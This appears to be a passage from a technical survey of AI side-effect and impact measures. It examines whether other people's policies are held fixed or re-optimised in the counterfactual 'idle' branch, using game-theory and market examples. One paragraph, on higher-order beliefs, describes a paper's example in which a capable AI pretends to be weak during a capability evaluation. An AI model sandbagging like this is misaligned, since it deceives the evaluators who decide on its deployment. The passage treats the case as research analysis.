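Forcing workers to attend also differs from observing that they attended. In the equilibrium where some attend, every graduate is hard-working, so the average payoff among graduates is 4. Forced attendance gives 3.5 because lazy workers attend too. A designer who estimates the idle branch from days when the AI happened to idle could make a similar mistake. If the AI idles mainly in dry weather, the designer can learn little from those days about what would happen if it idled in a storm.

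Past behaviour may not include the relevant case. The paper's main example of an announced change is a lottery that sends half of all workers to university at random. Workers do not attend at random in any equilibrium of the original game. Under the lottery, the firm again learns nothing from a degree and hires everyone, so workers get 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 on average.

### Several equilibria, several answers

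A causal query has one answer for each equilibrium of the game, so it can have several answers under either type of intervention. In the job market, the query about the hidden change has many answers because the original game has many equilibria. A query about an announced change has several answers if the changed game has several equilibria, as it might when two or more people have to adjust to one another as well as to the AI.

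Hammond and colleagues offer several ways to summarise a set of answers. An analyst can check whether a statement holds in every equilibrium or in at least one, report the lowest and highest values, or assign probabilities to the equilibria and average the results. For example, "workers forced to attend get at least 3 on average" is true in every equilibrium if the firm knows about the change, but only in some if it doesn't.

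An impact penalty has to be a single number, so the designer must choose the highest value across the equilibria, the lowest, or an average. Using the highest value penalises the AI for the worst plan that anyone else might have, even if nobody has such a plan. By using the lowest, the designer assumes that everyone would cope as well as any equilibrium allows. An average requires probabilities for the equilibria, which game theory usually doesn't provide.

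A study of the UK home insurance market shows how much the summary can matter. British regulators have to compare the effects of a proposed rule with what would happen without it, much as an impact measure compares an acting branch with an idle branch. In the study's model, two firms compete for customers. A policy costs a firm £206 to provide and is worth £296 to the customer. Switching firms takes time and trouble worth £38, which 72% of customers are willing to accept. The rest never switch. Each firm charges new customers £206 and renewing customers £244.

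The regulator proposed banning firms from charging new and existing customers different prices. Firms would know about the ban before setting their prices, so the ban is a pre-policy intervention. Before the ban, customers willing to switch are indifferent about doing so, and there are four equilibria, in which 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of customers switch. After the ban there are two, with 0% and 43.2%. If each equilibrium has equal weight, average switching falls from 36% to 21.6%, a drop of 14.4 percentage points. But if any equilibrium before the ban can be compared with any after it, the effect could range from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 43.2.

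The effect on customers' welfare doesn't depend on the equilibrium. The larger firm raises its single price to £288 and the smaller one charges £250, because they earn more from customers who never leave than they would by competing for the others. The average customer's benefit, after paying for the policy and any switching, falls from £52 to about £23. An analyst who assumed that firms would extend their £206 offer to everyone would have predicted a rise to £90. The model is very simple, as its authors stress.

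In *Equilibrium Causal Games*, Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026) handle multiple equilibria by including in the model a rule for selecting one of them. After each intervention, the analyst solves the game again and applies this rule. The analyst can also intervene on the rule itself to check how far an answer depends on it. All their results are for games they call selection-stable, and someone still has to justify the rule.

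They also allow different assumptions about how agents choose. One is logit response, in which an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × the action's expected payoff). Every action has some chance of being chosen, but actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely, increasingly so as λ grows.

In the job market, this would remove the uncertainty about q. If each decision follows the logit rule when it comes up, a few workers of both kinds always attend university, and hard-working ones attend more often because attending lowers their payoff by less. More than half of graduates are then hard-working, so the firm prefers to hire them. As λ grows, the firm hires nearly all graduates, and the payoff from hidden forced attendance approaches 3.5. Assuming that people sometimes make mistakes, and make worse ones less often, has replaced a range of 5 with a single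 value. The designer would have to investigate whether the AI's neighbours make mistakes in this way.

### Which facts carry over to the idle branch?

An idle branch often belongs to a particular run, like the alternative run in the sepsis example. Asking about it is then a counterfactual query, which combines an observation of what happened with an intervention.

Suppose we ask what a worker who did not attend university would have received if forced to attend without the firm's knowledge. In the equilibrium where some workers attend, only a third of non-graduates are hard-working, so attending would have reduced this worker's payoff by 5/3 on average. The firm hires all graduates in this equilibrium, so the answer is 5 − 5/3 = 10/3. In the equilibrium where nobody attends, the answer is again 5q − 1.5. Hammond and colleagues give only 7/2, but their own payoffs again allow every value from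 −1.5 to 3.5.

Counterfactuals also require an assumption about agents who act at random. Suppose the firm hires non-graduates with probability 0.8 and has just hired one. Would it also have hired this worker in a slightly different situation? As in the sepsis work, the probabilities alone don't determine the answer, so the authors assume by default that an agent randomises independently in each situation and under each rule. Partly for such reasons, game-theoretic counterfactuals remain contentious, and the survey *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) leaves them out because their practical usefulness is in doubt.

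The analyst may know which equilibrium people were in when the AI acted. If people can choose new rules in the idle branch, the analyst has to decide how much of that knowledge still applies there. With a post-policy intervention, everyone keeps their rules, so all of it applies. For pre-policy interventions, the paper describes two principles for deciding this.

Under the simplicity principle, the analyst discards what they know about people's rules and solves the changed game from scratch. Under the closest possible world principle, the analyst keeps as many of the actual rules as possible and recalculates only those that the intervention could affect.

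Suppose an AI waters a park, and two cyclists who meet there every morning both keep left. Both keeping right would also be an equilibrium. Under the simplicity principle, the branch where the AI is idle has two solutions. In one of them the cyclists keep right, so turning off the sprinklers appears to make them change sides. Under the closest possible world principle, they still keep left, because no arrow leads from the AI's rule to the cyclists' rules.

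The simplicity principle can even assign an impact to an AI that has always been idle. Replacing its rule with "always idle" changes nothing, but the analyst still compares cyclists on the left with cyclists on the right. Hammond and colleagues use this principle for most of their paper because it is easier to apply and closer to earlier work, and they give an algorithm for the closest possible world principle in an appendix. That principle looks better for measuring impact, since the aim is to isolate what the AI changed, but it may not always single out one equilibrium. If the sprinklers made one side of the path slippery, the cyclists' rules would depend on the AI's, and the analyst would have to solve for them again.

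### When only some people know

In practice, some people hear that an AI is going to idle and others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, by Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, extends causal games to cover this case. Each agent has a list of the interventions it can see, and chooses its decision rule for the game with those interventions applied.

They first show that any intervention is a combination of four basic operations: setting an ordinary node, setting a mechanism node, adding a node and removing one. Their algorithm then works as follows, in the order that their definitions require:

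1. Sort the operations into batches and the agents into groups, so that each group sees the game as it stands after a particular batch. A later batch can undo an earlier one, which allows two groups to see quite different games.
2. Apply the first batch and find the equilibria of the resulting game. If there are several, pick one at random.
3. Fix the rules of the agents who won't see any later batch.
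4. Apply the next batch, solve the game again with those rules fixed, and fix the rules of the next group. Continue until no batches remain.
5. Calculate the outcome from the final set of rules.

This calculation gives the post-policy answer if nobody sees the intervention and the pre-policy answer if everyone does. Because the algorithm picks one equilibrium at random, a single run can miss other possible answers. In the job market, one run with hidden forced attendance could return −1.5 and another 3.5. The calculation is intractable in general and practical only for games with few agents and actions and a fairly simple diagram.

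Commitment is one application of the method. In the game below, the leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column, with the leader's payoff listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower expects Top and chooses Left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to Bottom and the follower knows this, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 3. In a causal game, this commitment is the pre-policy intervention do(Π = always Bottom), where Π is the leader's decision rule.

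If the follower doesn't know about the commitment, the follower still chooses Left and the leader gets 1. (The paper gives 2 for this case, but its payoff table implies 1.) The same change of rule therefore raises the leader's payoff by 1 if the follower knows about it and lowers it by 1 if not. By analogy, a designer who held the follower's policy fixed when measuring the effect of an AI's commitment would get the direction of the effect wrong.

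The leader can do still better by committing to a random choice. If the leader plays Top with probability p and the follower plays Left with probability q, the leader's expected payoff is p − 2q + 3. The follower prefers Right as long as p is below 2/3. Committing to p = 1/2 gives the leader 3.5, and committing to p = 2/3 gives 11/3, or about 3.67, if the follower still chooses Right. But at p = 2/3 the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets only 5/3 if the follower chooses Left. The 11/3 figure therefore assumes that the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour, and even a commitment that everyone can see may have more than one possible effect.

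Engineers can use pre-policy interventions to influence which equilibrium a group of agents reaches. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies these interventions (under the name "pre-strategy interventions") to a targeted agent while the group is learning, to guide the whole group towards a desired outcome.

Mishra and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to show that partial knowledge can have perverse effects. Alice and Bob each get one year in prison if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets five years. Suppose someone tells Alice that both will go free if both cooperate, then withdraws the offer before Bob chooses. Alice now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Bob sees only mutual defection, so he defects. If Alice is equally likely to cooperate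 or defect, the expected total sentence is 4.5 years, compared with 4 without the offer.

Alice goes wrong because she assumes Bob has heard the same offer. The algorithm builds in this assumption because each group solves the game as if everyone yet to choose sees what it sees. A neighbour who learns that an AI will idle might make the same mistake and expect everyone else to prepare.

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption and gives each agent its own model of the game and its own beliefs about other agents' models. Causal games build on MAIDs, or multi-agent influence diagrams. In the paper's example, a human evaluates an AI's capabilities. The human can see how capable the AI is and wants to deploy it only if it reports this honestly. The AI believes that the human can't see its capabilities and that the human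 wants to deploy only a weak system. A highly capable AI therefore pretends to be weak, and the human, who can see the deception, refuses to deploy it. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the real game or of the game the AI believes it is playing, so neither holding equilibrium policies fixed nor re-solving for them would predict it.

Foxabbott and colleagues suggest modelling such agents by how deeply they reason about others. At depth 0, an agent treats everyone else's policy as a fixed part of its surroundings and finds its own best policy. At greater depths, it works out what others would do given their beliefs, with their reasoning at least one level shallower than its own. People in an idle branch could therefore choose new policies while each assumes that nobody else will.

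### "The AI idles" as a query

Let A be the AI's action and Π_A its rule. Let D be what other people do, d what they did in the acting branch, and Π_D their rules. The assumptions a designer can make about other people then become the following queries:

| Assumption | Intervention | Other people's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen actions | do(A = idle, D = d) | Irrelevant, since D is already set |
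| Fixed policies | do(A = idle) | The same as before |
| Re-optimised policies | do(Π_A = always idle) | Solved again, given that the AI idles |

For a farmer whose rule is to hire a pump when water appears, these queries give the costs of 10, 5 and 3 from the pump example. If the AI acts more than once, the first two queries set each of its actions to idle. To answer the fixed-policies query, we need to know which rules people actually follow, including for situations they have never met. To answer the re-optimised query, we need to know what people want and what options they have, and we need a way to choose among equilibria if there are several.

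If only some people know that the AI will idle, do(Π_A = always idle) belongs on their lists of visible interventions and on nobody else's. The algorithm first fixes the rules of the uninformed, and the informed then choose their best responses to an idle AI and to neighbours who haven't prepared for it.

Mishra and colleagues describe an operation that removes a node from the diagram, and Dadgostari and Nazemi describe one that changes the set of players. Either can represent an AI that is absent rather than idle. A designer who wants to count the effect of the AI's mere presence should compare the branch where the AI acts with one where it is absent.

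*MACIE* (2025) implements a version of the fixed-policies query for teams of artificial agents. To explain how much each agent contributes to the team's result, it replaces that agent's actions with those of a baseline policy, such as taking no action. A learned causal model then simulates how the other agents and the environment respond, and the method repeats this with different baseline sequences. If the agent never idled while the model was learning, the simulated responses to its inaction are guesses about off-path behaviour.

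## What do published impact measures assume about other people?

Papers that propose impact measures rarely discuss what stays fixed in the idle branch, but a reader can usually work it out from one definition. Most measures keep other people's policies fixed, and researchers who explain this choice mainly say it makes the problem easier to solve. The exceptions are some measures of influence, which freeze other agents' actions, and some measures of power, which let people choose their own policies.

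### People as part of the environment

Krakovna and colleagues define relative reachability on a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. An MDP has states, actions, rewards and a transition function p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of moving from state s to s′ when the AI takes action a. The only actions in the model are the AI's, so anything other people do has to be part of p.

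To see what this implies, start from a fuller model in which a person acts too. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability of reaching s′ if the AI does a and the person does b, and let h(b | s) be the probability that the person does b in state s. Averaging over the person's actions gives the MDP's transition function:

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ h(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The person's policy h is now built into p. To simulate the idle branch, the designer replaces a with the idle action and leaves p unchanged. The world passes through different states, but the person still follows h in reacting to them. This is the fixed-policies query, do(A = idle).

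Before the season, the field is dry in both branches. Because h depends only on the state, the farmer does the same thing in both, so the result for the pump is 5 or 10, depending on h, but never 3.

A designer could get round this by making announcements part of the state. "Dry field, idling announced" would then be a different state from "dry field, nothing announced", and a fixed rule could tell the farmer to install a pump only in the first. But the idle branch would have to begin with an announcement. In Krakovna and colleagues' model, the idle action "has the same effect as the agent being turned off" for one time step, and nobody hears about it beforehand. (Armstrong and Levinstein's earlier version, in which nobody ever turns the AI on, at least gives people something to notice.)

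Attainable utility preservation, the method from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), works the same way. Its penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where a₀ is the baseline action, usually doing nothing, and Qᵢ is how well the AI could do at the i-th of several auxiliary goals after taking the action. Both terms use the same transition function, and therefore the same people with the same habits. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still presents the method in this form, with an MDP and a single baseline action.

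### Whose options do these measures count?

Both measures contain a maximum, which might suggest that people get to re-optimise. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x, y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The maximum runs over the AI's own policies. For each state y, the AI may switch to whatever policy gets it there fastest, while everyone else keeps the rule built into p. The maximum in attainable utility also runs over the AI's policies, with one best policy for each goal.

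These measures count the AI's options, so other people affect the result only by helping or hindering the AI. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna described relative reachability as comparing the options the agent has after acting with those it would have had if it had done nothing.

Suppose an AI drops a crate on a path and can't lift it. If a passer-by's rule is to clear crates away, which takes two steps, the AI can get back to a clear path by waiting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the reachability of the clear path is 0.9² = 0.81, a loss of 0.19 compared with never dropping the crate. If the passer-by's rule is to walk round crates, the clear path can't be reached and the loss is 1. The measure gives the AI a lower impact when the passer-by is helpful, and it doesn't count the passer-by's effort.

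The maximum also makes the designer depend more on off-path behaviour. Relative reachability averages over every possible state, including those the AI does not intend to reach, so the designer needs to know how people would react while the AI was trying to reach each one. On AXRP, Krakovna said that any difference from the idle world counts as caused by the agent. If p wrongly predicts that the farmer would leave the field under water, the extra 5 also counts as caused by the AI.

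### Counting effects on people directly

Other measures count effects on people directly, some of them with a model of what people want. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term to the AI's reward for how well others can expect to do in the state it leaves behind, much as courtesy terms for self-driving cars count the inconvenience to other drivers. When the AI reaches its final state s′, it receives

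α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r is the task reward and V is a value function, which gives the reward someone can expect from a state onwards. The designer doesn't know what people want, so there are several possible value functions, each with a probability P(V). The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the AI gives to its own reward and to other people's.

In the paper's test world, which is based on Minecraft, agents share tools from a shed. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone else will need the AI's hammer, which is worth 10 to them if it is in the shed and nothing if it isn't. With γ and both weights equal to 1, returning the hammer adds 3 to the AI's reward, so the AI returns it if the trip reduces that reward by less than 3.

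People's goals are therefore sampled, but their policies are fixed. The paper says, "Those others are not learning their behavior". In the main version, other people act only after the AI has finished, so they can respond to what it leaves behind but can't prepare for it. A sensible farmer would hire a pump afterwards but never install one in advance. In another version, everyone acts at once, and the paper keeps the others' policies fixed "to ensure that the overall problem is Markovian", meaning that it remains an MDP.

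Rewarding the AI for other people's success encourages it to help as well as to avoid harm. To reward only the avoidance of harm, the researchers replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This brings back the starting-state baseline and its problem of counting losses that would have happened anyway. A follow-up by the same group, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), presents caring about others' future wellbeing and agency as a way for an AI to respect people with different values.

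Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, object that an AI can't easily find out other people's rewards. Their agent judges another person's situation by imagining itself in that person's place. It learns value functions Qᵢ for a set of randomly generated goals and uses them in two terms. The first is a penalty for reducing its own prospects, Qᵢ(s, a), below what they would be if it did nothing for one step. The second is an empathy term, the average of

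Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, idle)

where s_other is the state from the other person's position. The calculation gives that person the AI's own abilities and assumes that they would use them well.

In the experiments, however, the other person never moves. The test world is based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, and a person may be trapped in a vat along the way. With only the task reward, the agent freed the person 98.7% of the time, because smashing the vat opened a shortcut. Adding the side-effect penalty reduced the rescue rate to 0.3%, and adding the empathy term as well raised it to 99.8%. With both terms, the agent left an empty vat intact 99.2% of the time.

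With only the side-effect penalty, the agent leaves the person in the vat, because smashing the vat closes off options and the penalty compares only the agent's own prospects. The empathy term corrects this, but it depends on a comparison case in which the agent does nothing, the person can't climb out, and no one else helps. If bystanders followed a policy of helping, the measured benefit of the same rescue would be smaller.

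*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that helps one person, the user, while another, the bystander, is nearby. The paper measures the bystander's empowerment, which is the mutual information between the bystander's actions and the state some steps later. This requires no model of what the bystander wants. A bystander who chooses equally often between two actions that lead to different states has 1 bit of empowerment, which falls to 0 if the assistant's behaviour makes both actions lead to the same state. Disempowerment is the bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, minus their empowerment with the trained assistant.

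Measuring a bystander's empowerment catches a harm that reachability can miss. A state may remain reachable only because other agents bring it about, when the bystander's own actions no longer make any difference. In gridworlds where an assistant moved boxes to help the user, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of randomly generated layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. A more capable assistant did not always make the loss worse.

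Yang and colleagues fix the user's and bystander's policies to isolate the effect of the assistant's learning, and to show that the harm can arise even in this simple case. They note that real people might adapt after repeated disempowerment, and say that their study is not an equilibrium analysis. But the result depends on the bystander's habits, because empowerment is defined as mutual information, which can't exceed the uncertainty in the bystander's actions. A bystander who always does the same thing therefore has an empowerment of 0 with any assistant and can't lose any, even if the assistant walls them in.

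### Influence between agents

Other researchers have measured how strongly one agent affects another without asking whether the effect is good or bad. The forum post *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* (midco, 2021) proposes a measure that starts from the rule "fix some arbitrary mixed strategy profile, then analyze expected utility". A mixed strategy profile is a list of everyone's policies, which can be random. The IMPACT of an action is, roughly, how much the expected outcome changes when an observer who already knows the policies learns that a player took that action.

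Suppose the AI pumps with probability 0.9, and the farmer's fixed policy is to hire a pump if water appears. The farmer's expected cost is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If an observer learns that the AI idled, the expected cost rises to 5, so idling has an IMPACT of 4.5, and pumping has an IMPACT of −0.5. If the AI always pumps, pumping has an IMPACT of 0, because the observer learns nothing new. The measure's baseline is what the policies lead the observer to expect, so a perfectly reliable AI has no IMPACT however much people depend on it.

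The post's "illusory impact" example shows how fixed policies differ from frozen actions. Several players each toss a fair coin, and everyone wins if the number of heads is odd. If the others' policies are fixed, the chance of winning is one half whether a player's coin shows heads or tails, so no player has any IMPACT. But if an analyst freezes the others' coins as they landed, turning over that player's coin always changes the result.

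The post also proves that IMPACT is scarce, in that the variances of the IMPACTs of all the variables in a game add up to no more than the variance of the outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, a player's actions have no IMPACT on that player's own reward, because a player who randomises between actions must expect the same reward from each, or it would drop the worse ones.

Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine frozen actions with fixed policies. To find agent i's impact on agent j in a given state, they hold the other agents' current actions fixed and compute

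max Qⱼ − min Qⱼ

over the actions i could take. Qⱼ is agent j's expected long-term reward if everyone follows their existing policies from the next step onwards. The state impact measurement describes impact in a particular state, and the total impact measurement averages it over the states and actions that occur in play.

This measure compares the best and worst things i could do to j, so it doesn't use an idle branch. If the AI can only pump or idle, its impact on a farmer who would hire a pump if the AI idled is 5. If the AI could also pump river water onto the field, costing the farmer 20, its impact would be 20, even if it was very unlikely to do so.

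The researchers assume that every agent takes every available action with some positive probability. This excludes an AI that always pumps, but it ensures that idling sometimes happens, so the agents can learn from experience what follows. They prove that the error in the total impact measurement is at most twice the largest error in the estimated rewards, so if all the estimates are within 0.5 of the truth, the measured impact is within 1. *MAGIC* (2026), a more recent method for training teams of agents, also changes only one agent's action and holds its teammates' simultaneous actions fixed. A learned model then predicts how the teammates' futures would differ.

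*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) deals with harm that several robots cause together. In one example, each warehouse robot can safely carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor, but several doing so at once block the way for human workers. The paper's algorithm, RECON, divides the joint penalty among the robots using counterfactual neighbours, which are states that differ from the current one only in features that a given robot controls, such as the size of its shelf. Everything about the other robots is held fixed, as with frozen actions.

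Ignoring a tiny constant, a robot's unscaled blame is

b = ½ · (largest possible penalty + current penalty − lowest penalty the robot could have achieved alone)

RECON then scales these figures so that they add up to the current penalty. Suppose two robots block a corridor and incur the largest possible penalty, 10. The first could have lowered it to 6 by carrying a smaller shelf, and the second could not have lowered it at all. The first has b = ½ · (10 + 4) = 7 and the second has b = ½ · (10 + 0) = 5, so they receive penalties of about 5.8 and 4.2, which assigns 42% of the blame to the robot that had no way to help.

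After that, the robots do re-optimise, each recomputing its policy to avoid its share of the penalty as far as its task allows. But RECON worked out the shares for the old policies, and the researchers point out that those shares don't measure side effects under the new policies, so some may persist. Repeating the calculation after every change would take a lot of computation, so the researchers instead train a model to predict penalties in situations that have not come up, including the counterfactual neighbours.

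Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested this version with two real robots on a map where neither could avoid side effects entirely. Side effects occurred in 40.3% of states with the original policies, 10.3% with RECON, and 38.9% with difference rewards, an older method. Both methods hold the other robots fixed, so that assumption can't explain RECON's advantage over difference rewards. An adaptation of the *Be Considerate* reward did worse than no correction, at 46.8%. They explain that it reduced each robot's penalty and so made the robots less cautious. The human workers never act in any of these tests. In the warehouse simulation, they appear only as the reason a blocked corridor is bad.

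### Letting people choose

POWER, capitalised to distinguish it from the everyday word, measures an agent's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. It is the best reward the agent could get, averaged over the goals it might have. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends it to several players by fixing the other players' policies and measuring how well one player could do by changing its own. Applied to the farmer, this gives the re-optimised answer. The farmer's best policy costs 0 if the AI always pumps and 3 if it always idles, so idling reduces what the farmer can achieve by 3.

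POWER lets only one player re-optimise at a time, so adding it up across players can mislead when people compete. Stavrianos gives the example of two beginners at chess, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Each could beat the other's fixed policy by playing perfectly, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2, although their rewards always add up to 0. He proves that in any game where the rewards add up to a constant, total POWER is at least that constant, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium. A designer who adds up people's POWER outside equilibrium can therefore count gains that they could not all have at once.

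The measured impact also depends on when people optimise. A designer could let people choose their best policies in a world without the AI, then freeze those policies while the AI learns its own. This would suit an AI that learns much faster than people do. The farmer in that model installed a pump before the AI arrived and never reconsidered, so the cost is 3 whether the AI pumps or idles, and the measured impact on the farmer is 0.

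Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an AI whose objective is to increase people's power, rather than to stay close to a baseline. Their metric needs a model of how people choose, which they build in this order:

1. For each goal a person might have, work out how good each of the person's actions looks. The person has fixed beliefs about what other people will do, and assumes that the AI will take the worst action its commitments allow.
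2. Derive the person's policy, a mixture of habit and imperfect planning in which better-looking actions are more likely.
3. Choose the AI's policy, given the policies of all the people.
4. Calculate the probability V that the person would reach each goal with the AI's actual policy.
5. Compute the person's power in bits, W = log₂ Σ V², with the sum running over the goals.

(The exponent is adjustable, and the paper uses 2.) Suppose a robot has two buttons, one for tea and one for coffee. If the buttons are labelled and the robot always brings the drink on the label, a careful person gets whichever they want, and W = log₂(1 + 1) = 1. Without labels, the person presses a button at random and is right half the time, so W = log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1. The labels raise W by 2 bits, although the robot responds to each button the same way in both cases.

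People in this model re-optimise in response to the AI's promises, but not its plans. A rational farmer who has no promise from the AI assumes that it will idle, and installs a pump at a cost of 3 even if the AI goes on to pump. If the AI commits to pumping, the farmer installs nothing and pays 0. Heitzig and Potham write that they assume this caution "not for realism" but to give the AI a reason to make commitments. They also compute people's policies before the AI's, which means they don't have to choose among several equilibria. A designer who borrowed this model for an idle baseline would be treating it as a forecast, which Heitzig and Potham did not intend.

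In a small gridworld with one simulated person behind a locked door, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step out of the way in all five training runs, even though it didn't know where the person wanted to go. The paper also warns that the AI could exploit fixed beliefs by misleading people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs would help those people reach more goals.

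*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), the newer version, leaves the designer to supply the model of human behaviour. People's policies again don't depend on the AI's policy, which people can't observe, but they can depend on the AI's past actions, because those affect the current state. Suppose the AI idles for three seasons without warning, and the farmer's rule is to hire a pump in the first flood and install one before each later season. The total cost is 5 + 3 + 3 = 11, compared with 15 for a farmer who hired a pump every time and 9 if the AI had announced its plans at the start. A fixed policy that depends on past events can therefore come close to re-optimisation over a long period, but it doesn't let the farmer prepare for the first season.

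| Measure | Source | Other people's or agents' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Krakovna and colleagues | Policies fixed, inside the transition function |
| Attainable utility preservation | *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* | Policies fixed, inside the transition function |
| Considerate reward | Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues | Policies fixed, goals sampled |
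| Self-imagination and empathy | Tong and colleagues | The other person never moves |
| Bystander disempowerment | Yang and colleagues | Policies fixed |
| IMPACT | *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* | Policies fixed, actions sampled from them |
| Total and state impact | Pieroth and colleagues | Actions frozen for one step, then policies fixed |
| RECON | Rustagi and Saisubramanian | Frozen when assigning blame, re-optimised afterwards |
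| Multi-agent POWER | Stavrianos | One player's policy optimised, the rest fixed |
| Human power, 2025 | Heitzig and Potham | Imperfectly optimised, given the AI's commitments |
| Human power, 2026 | Heitzig and Potham | Policies fixed, but responsive to the AI's past behaviour |

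## When does letting people respond raise the measured impact, and when does it lower it?

Most published measures keep other people's policies fixed, so they leave out how people would change their plans if the AI were idle. Including those changes can raise or lower the measured impact. If many people contribute to the measured quantity, such as the amount of a product on sale, the direction depends on whether they offset what the AI does or join in. If the measure is one person's welfare, letting that person re-optimise can only improve their welfare in the case where the AI is idle, but this isn't guaranteed when several people respond at once.

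### Effects on a shared quantity

Suppose other people change their contribution to some total by b units for each unit the AI changes its own. If the AI changes its contribution by Δ, the total changes by

Δ + bΔ = (1 + b)Δ

The first term, Δ, is the direct effect, which a designer measures by holding everyone else's contribution fixed. Other people's responses multiply it by 1 + b.

Take a robot that collects 10 bags of litter a week in a park where volunteers also pick up litter.

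| b | Volunteers' response | Change in bags collected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 bags more | +13 |
| 0 | None | +10 |
| −0.4 | 4 bags fewer | +6 |
| −1 | 10 bags fewer | 0 |
| −1.5 | 15 bags fewer | −5 |
| −2.5 | 25 bags fewer | −15 |

Responses enlarge the effect when b is positive, reduce it when b is between −1 and 0, and reverse it when b is below −1. Many impact penalties depend only on the size of a change, not its direction. Responses lower such a penalty when b is between −2 and 0, and raise it when b is below −2 because the reversed effect is then larger than the direct one.

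When the others are firms, b depends on what one more unit is worth to them. Let M be a rival's marginal profit, its gain from selling one more unit. A rival that has chosen its best output has M = 0. If the AI sells one more unit and the rival adjusts by b, M has to return to 0, so

b = −(change in M per unit sold by the AI) / (change in M per unit sold by the rival)

The denominator is negative at a best response, because otherwise the rival would gain by selling more. So b is positive if the AI's extra unit raises the rival's marginal profit and negative if it lowers it. In *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983), Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer call products strategic complements if more aggressive play by one firm (a lower price or a higher output) raises its competitors' marginal profits, and strategic substitutes if it lowers them.

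Bulow and colleagues show that competition in prices and competition in outputs can each produce either pattern, so a designer can't tell which case applies just from knowing which one firms choose. Prices are strategic complements when demand is linear, for example. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus the other's price. Each seller then maximises its profit by charging 3 plus a quarter of the other's price. If the AI seller raises its price by 4, the rival raises its own by 1, and a customer who buys one unit from each pays 5 more, instead of the 4 more they would pay if the rival's price stayed fixed.

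### A market with two sellers

Suppose an AI and a human rival sell the same product, with no costs, at a price of 12 minus their total output. Each chooses its output without seeing the other's, so the rival's policy is just a quantity, and fixing its policy is the same as freezing its action. If the AI sells a and the rival sells x, the rival's profit is x(12 − a − x). Its best response is x = 6 − a/2, so b = −1/2. In equilibrium, each sells 4 units at a price of 4.

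| | AI sells 4 | AI idles, rival fixed | AI idles, rival re-optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's output | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Price | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Rival's profit | 16 | 32 | 36 |
| Buyers' gain | 32 | 8 | 18 |

(The buyers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay, which in this market is half the square of total output.)

Letting the rival re-optimise lowers the AI's measured effect on the price but raises its measured harm to the rival. With the rival fixed, the AI lowers the price by 4 and the rival's profit by 16. When the rival re-optimises, the AI lowers the price by only 2, as the factor 1 + b = 1/2 predicts, but it lowers the rival's profit by 20.

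The rival's profit and the buyers' gain total 48 when the AI acts. When it stays idle, they total 40 if the rival is held fixed and 54 if the rival re-optimises. The AI's action therefore leaves everyone except its owner 8 better off under the first assumption and 6 worse off under the second.

More competitors dampen the price effect further. With n rivals, each produces (12 − a)/(n + 1) in equilibrium, so together they replace n/(n + 1) of any output the AI withdraws. If there are nine rivals, the AI's effect on the price is a tenth of its direct effect.

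The effect reverses in a market like this only if the rival's marginal cost falls faster than the price as the rival sells more. Suppose making x units costs the rival 9x − ¾x², and its best response when the AI sells a units is to sell 6 − 2a. If the AI sells one unit, the rival sells 4 and the price is 7. If the AI sells nothing and the rival stays at 4 units, the price is 8. If the rival re-optimises, it expands to 6 units, each extra one cheaper to make than the last, and the price falls to 6. The AI's one unit therefore lowers the price by 1 if the rival is held fixed, but raises it by 1 if the rival re-optimises.

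### How large are responses in practice?

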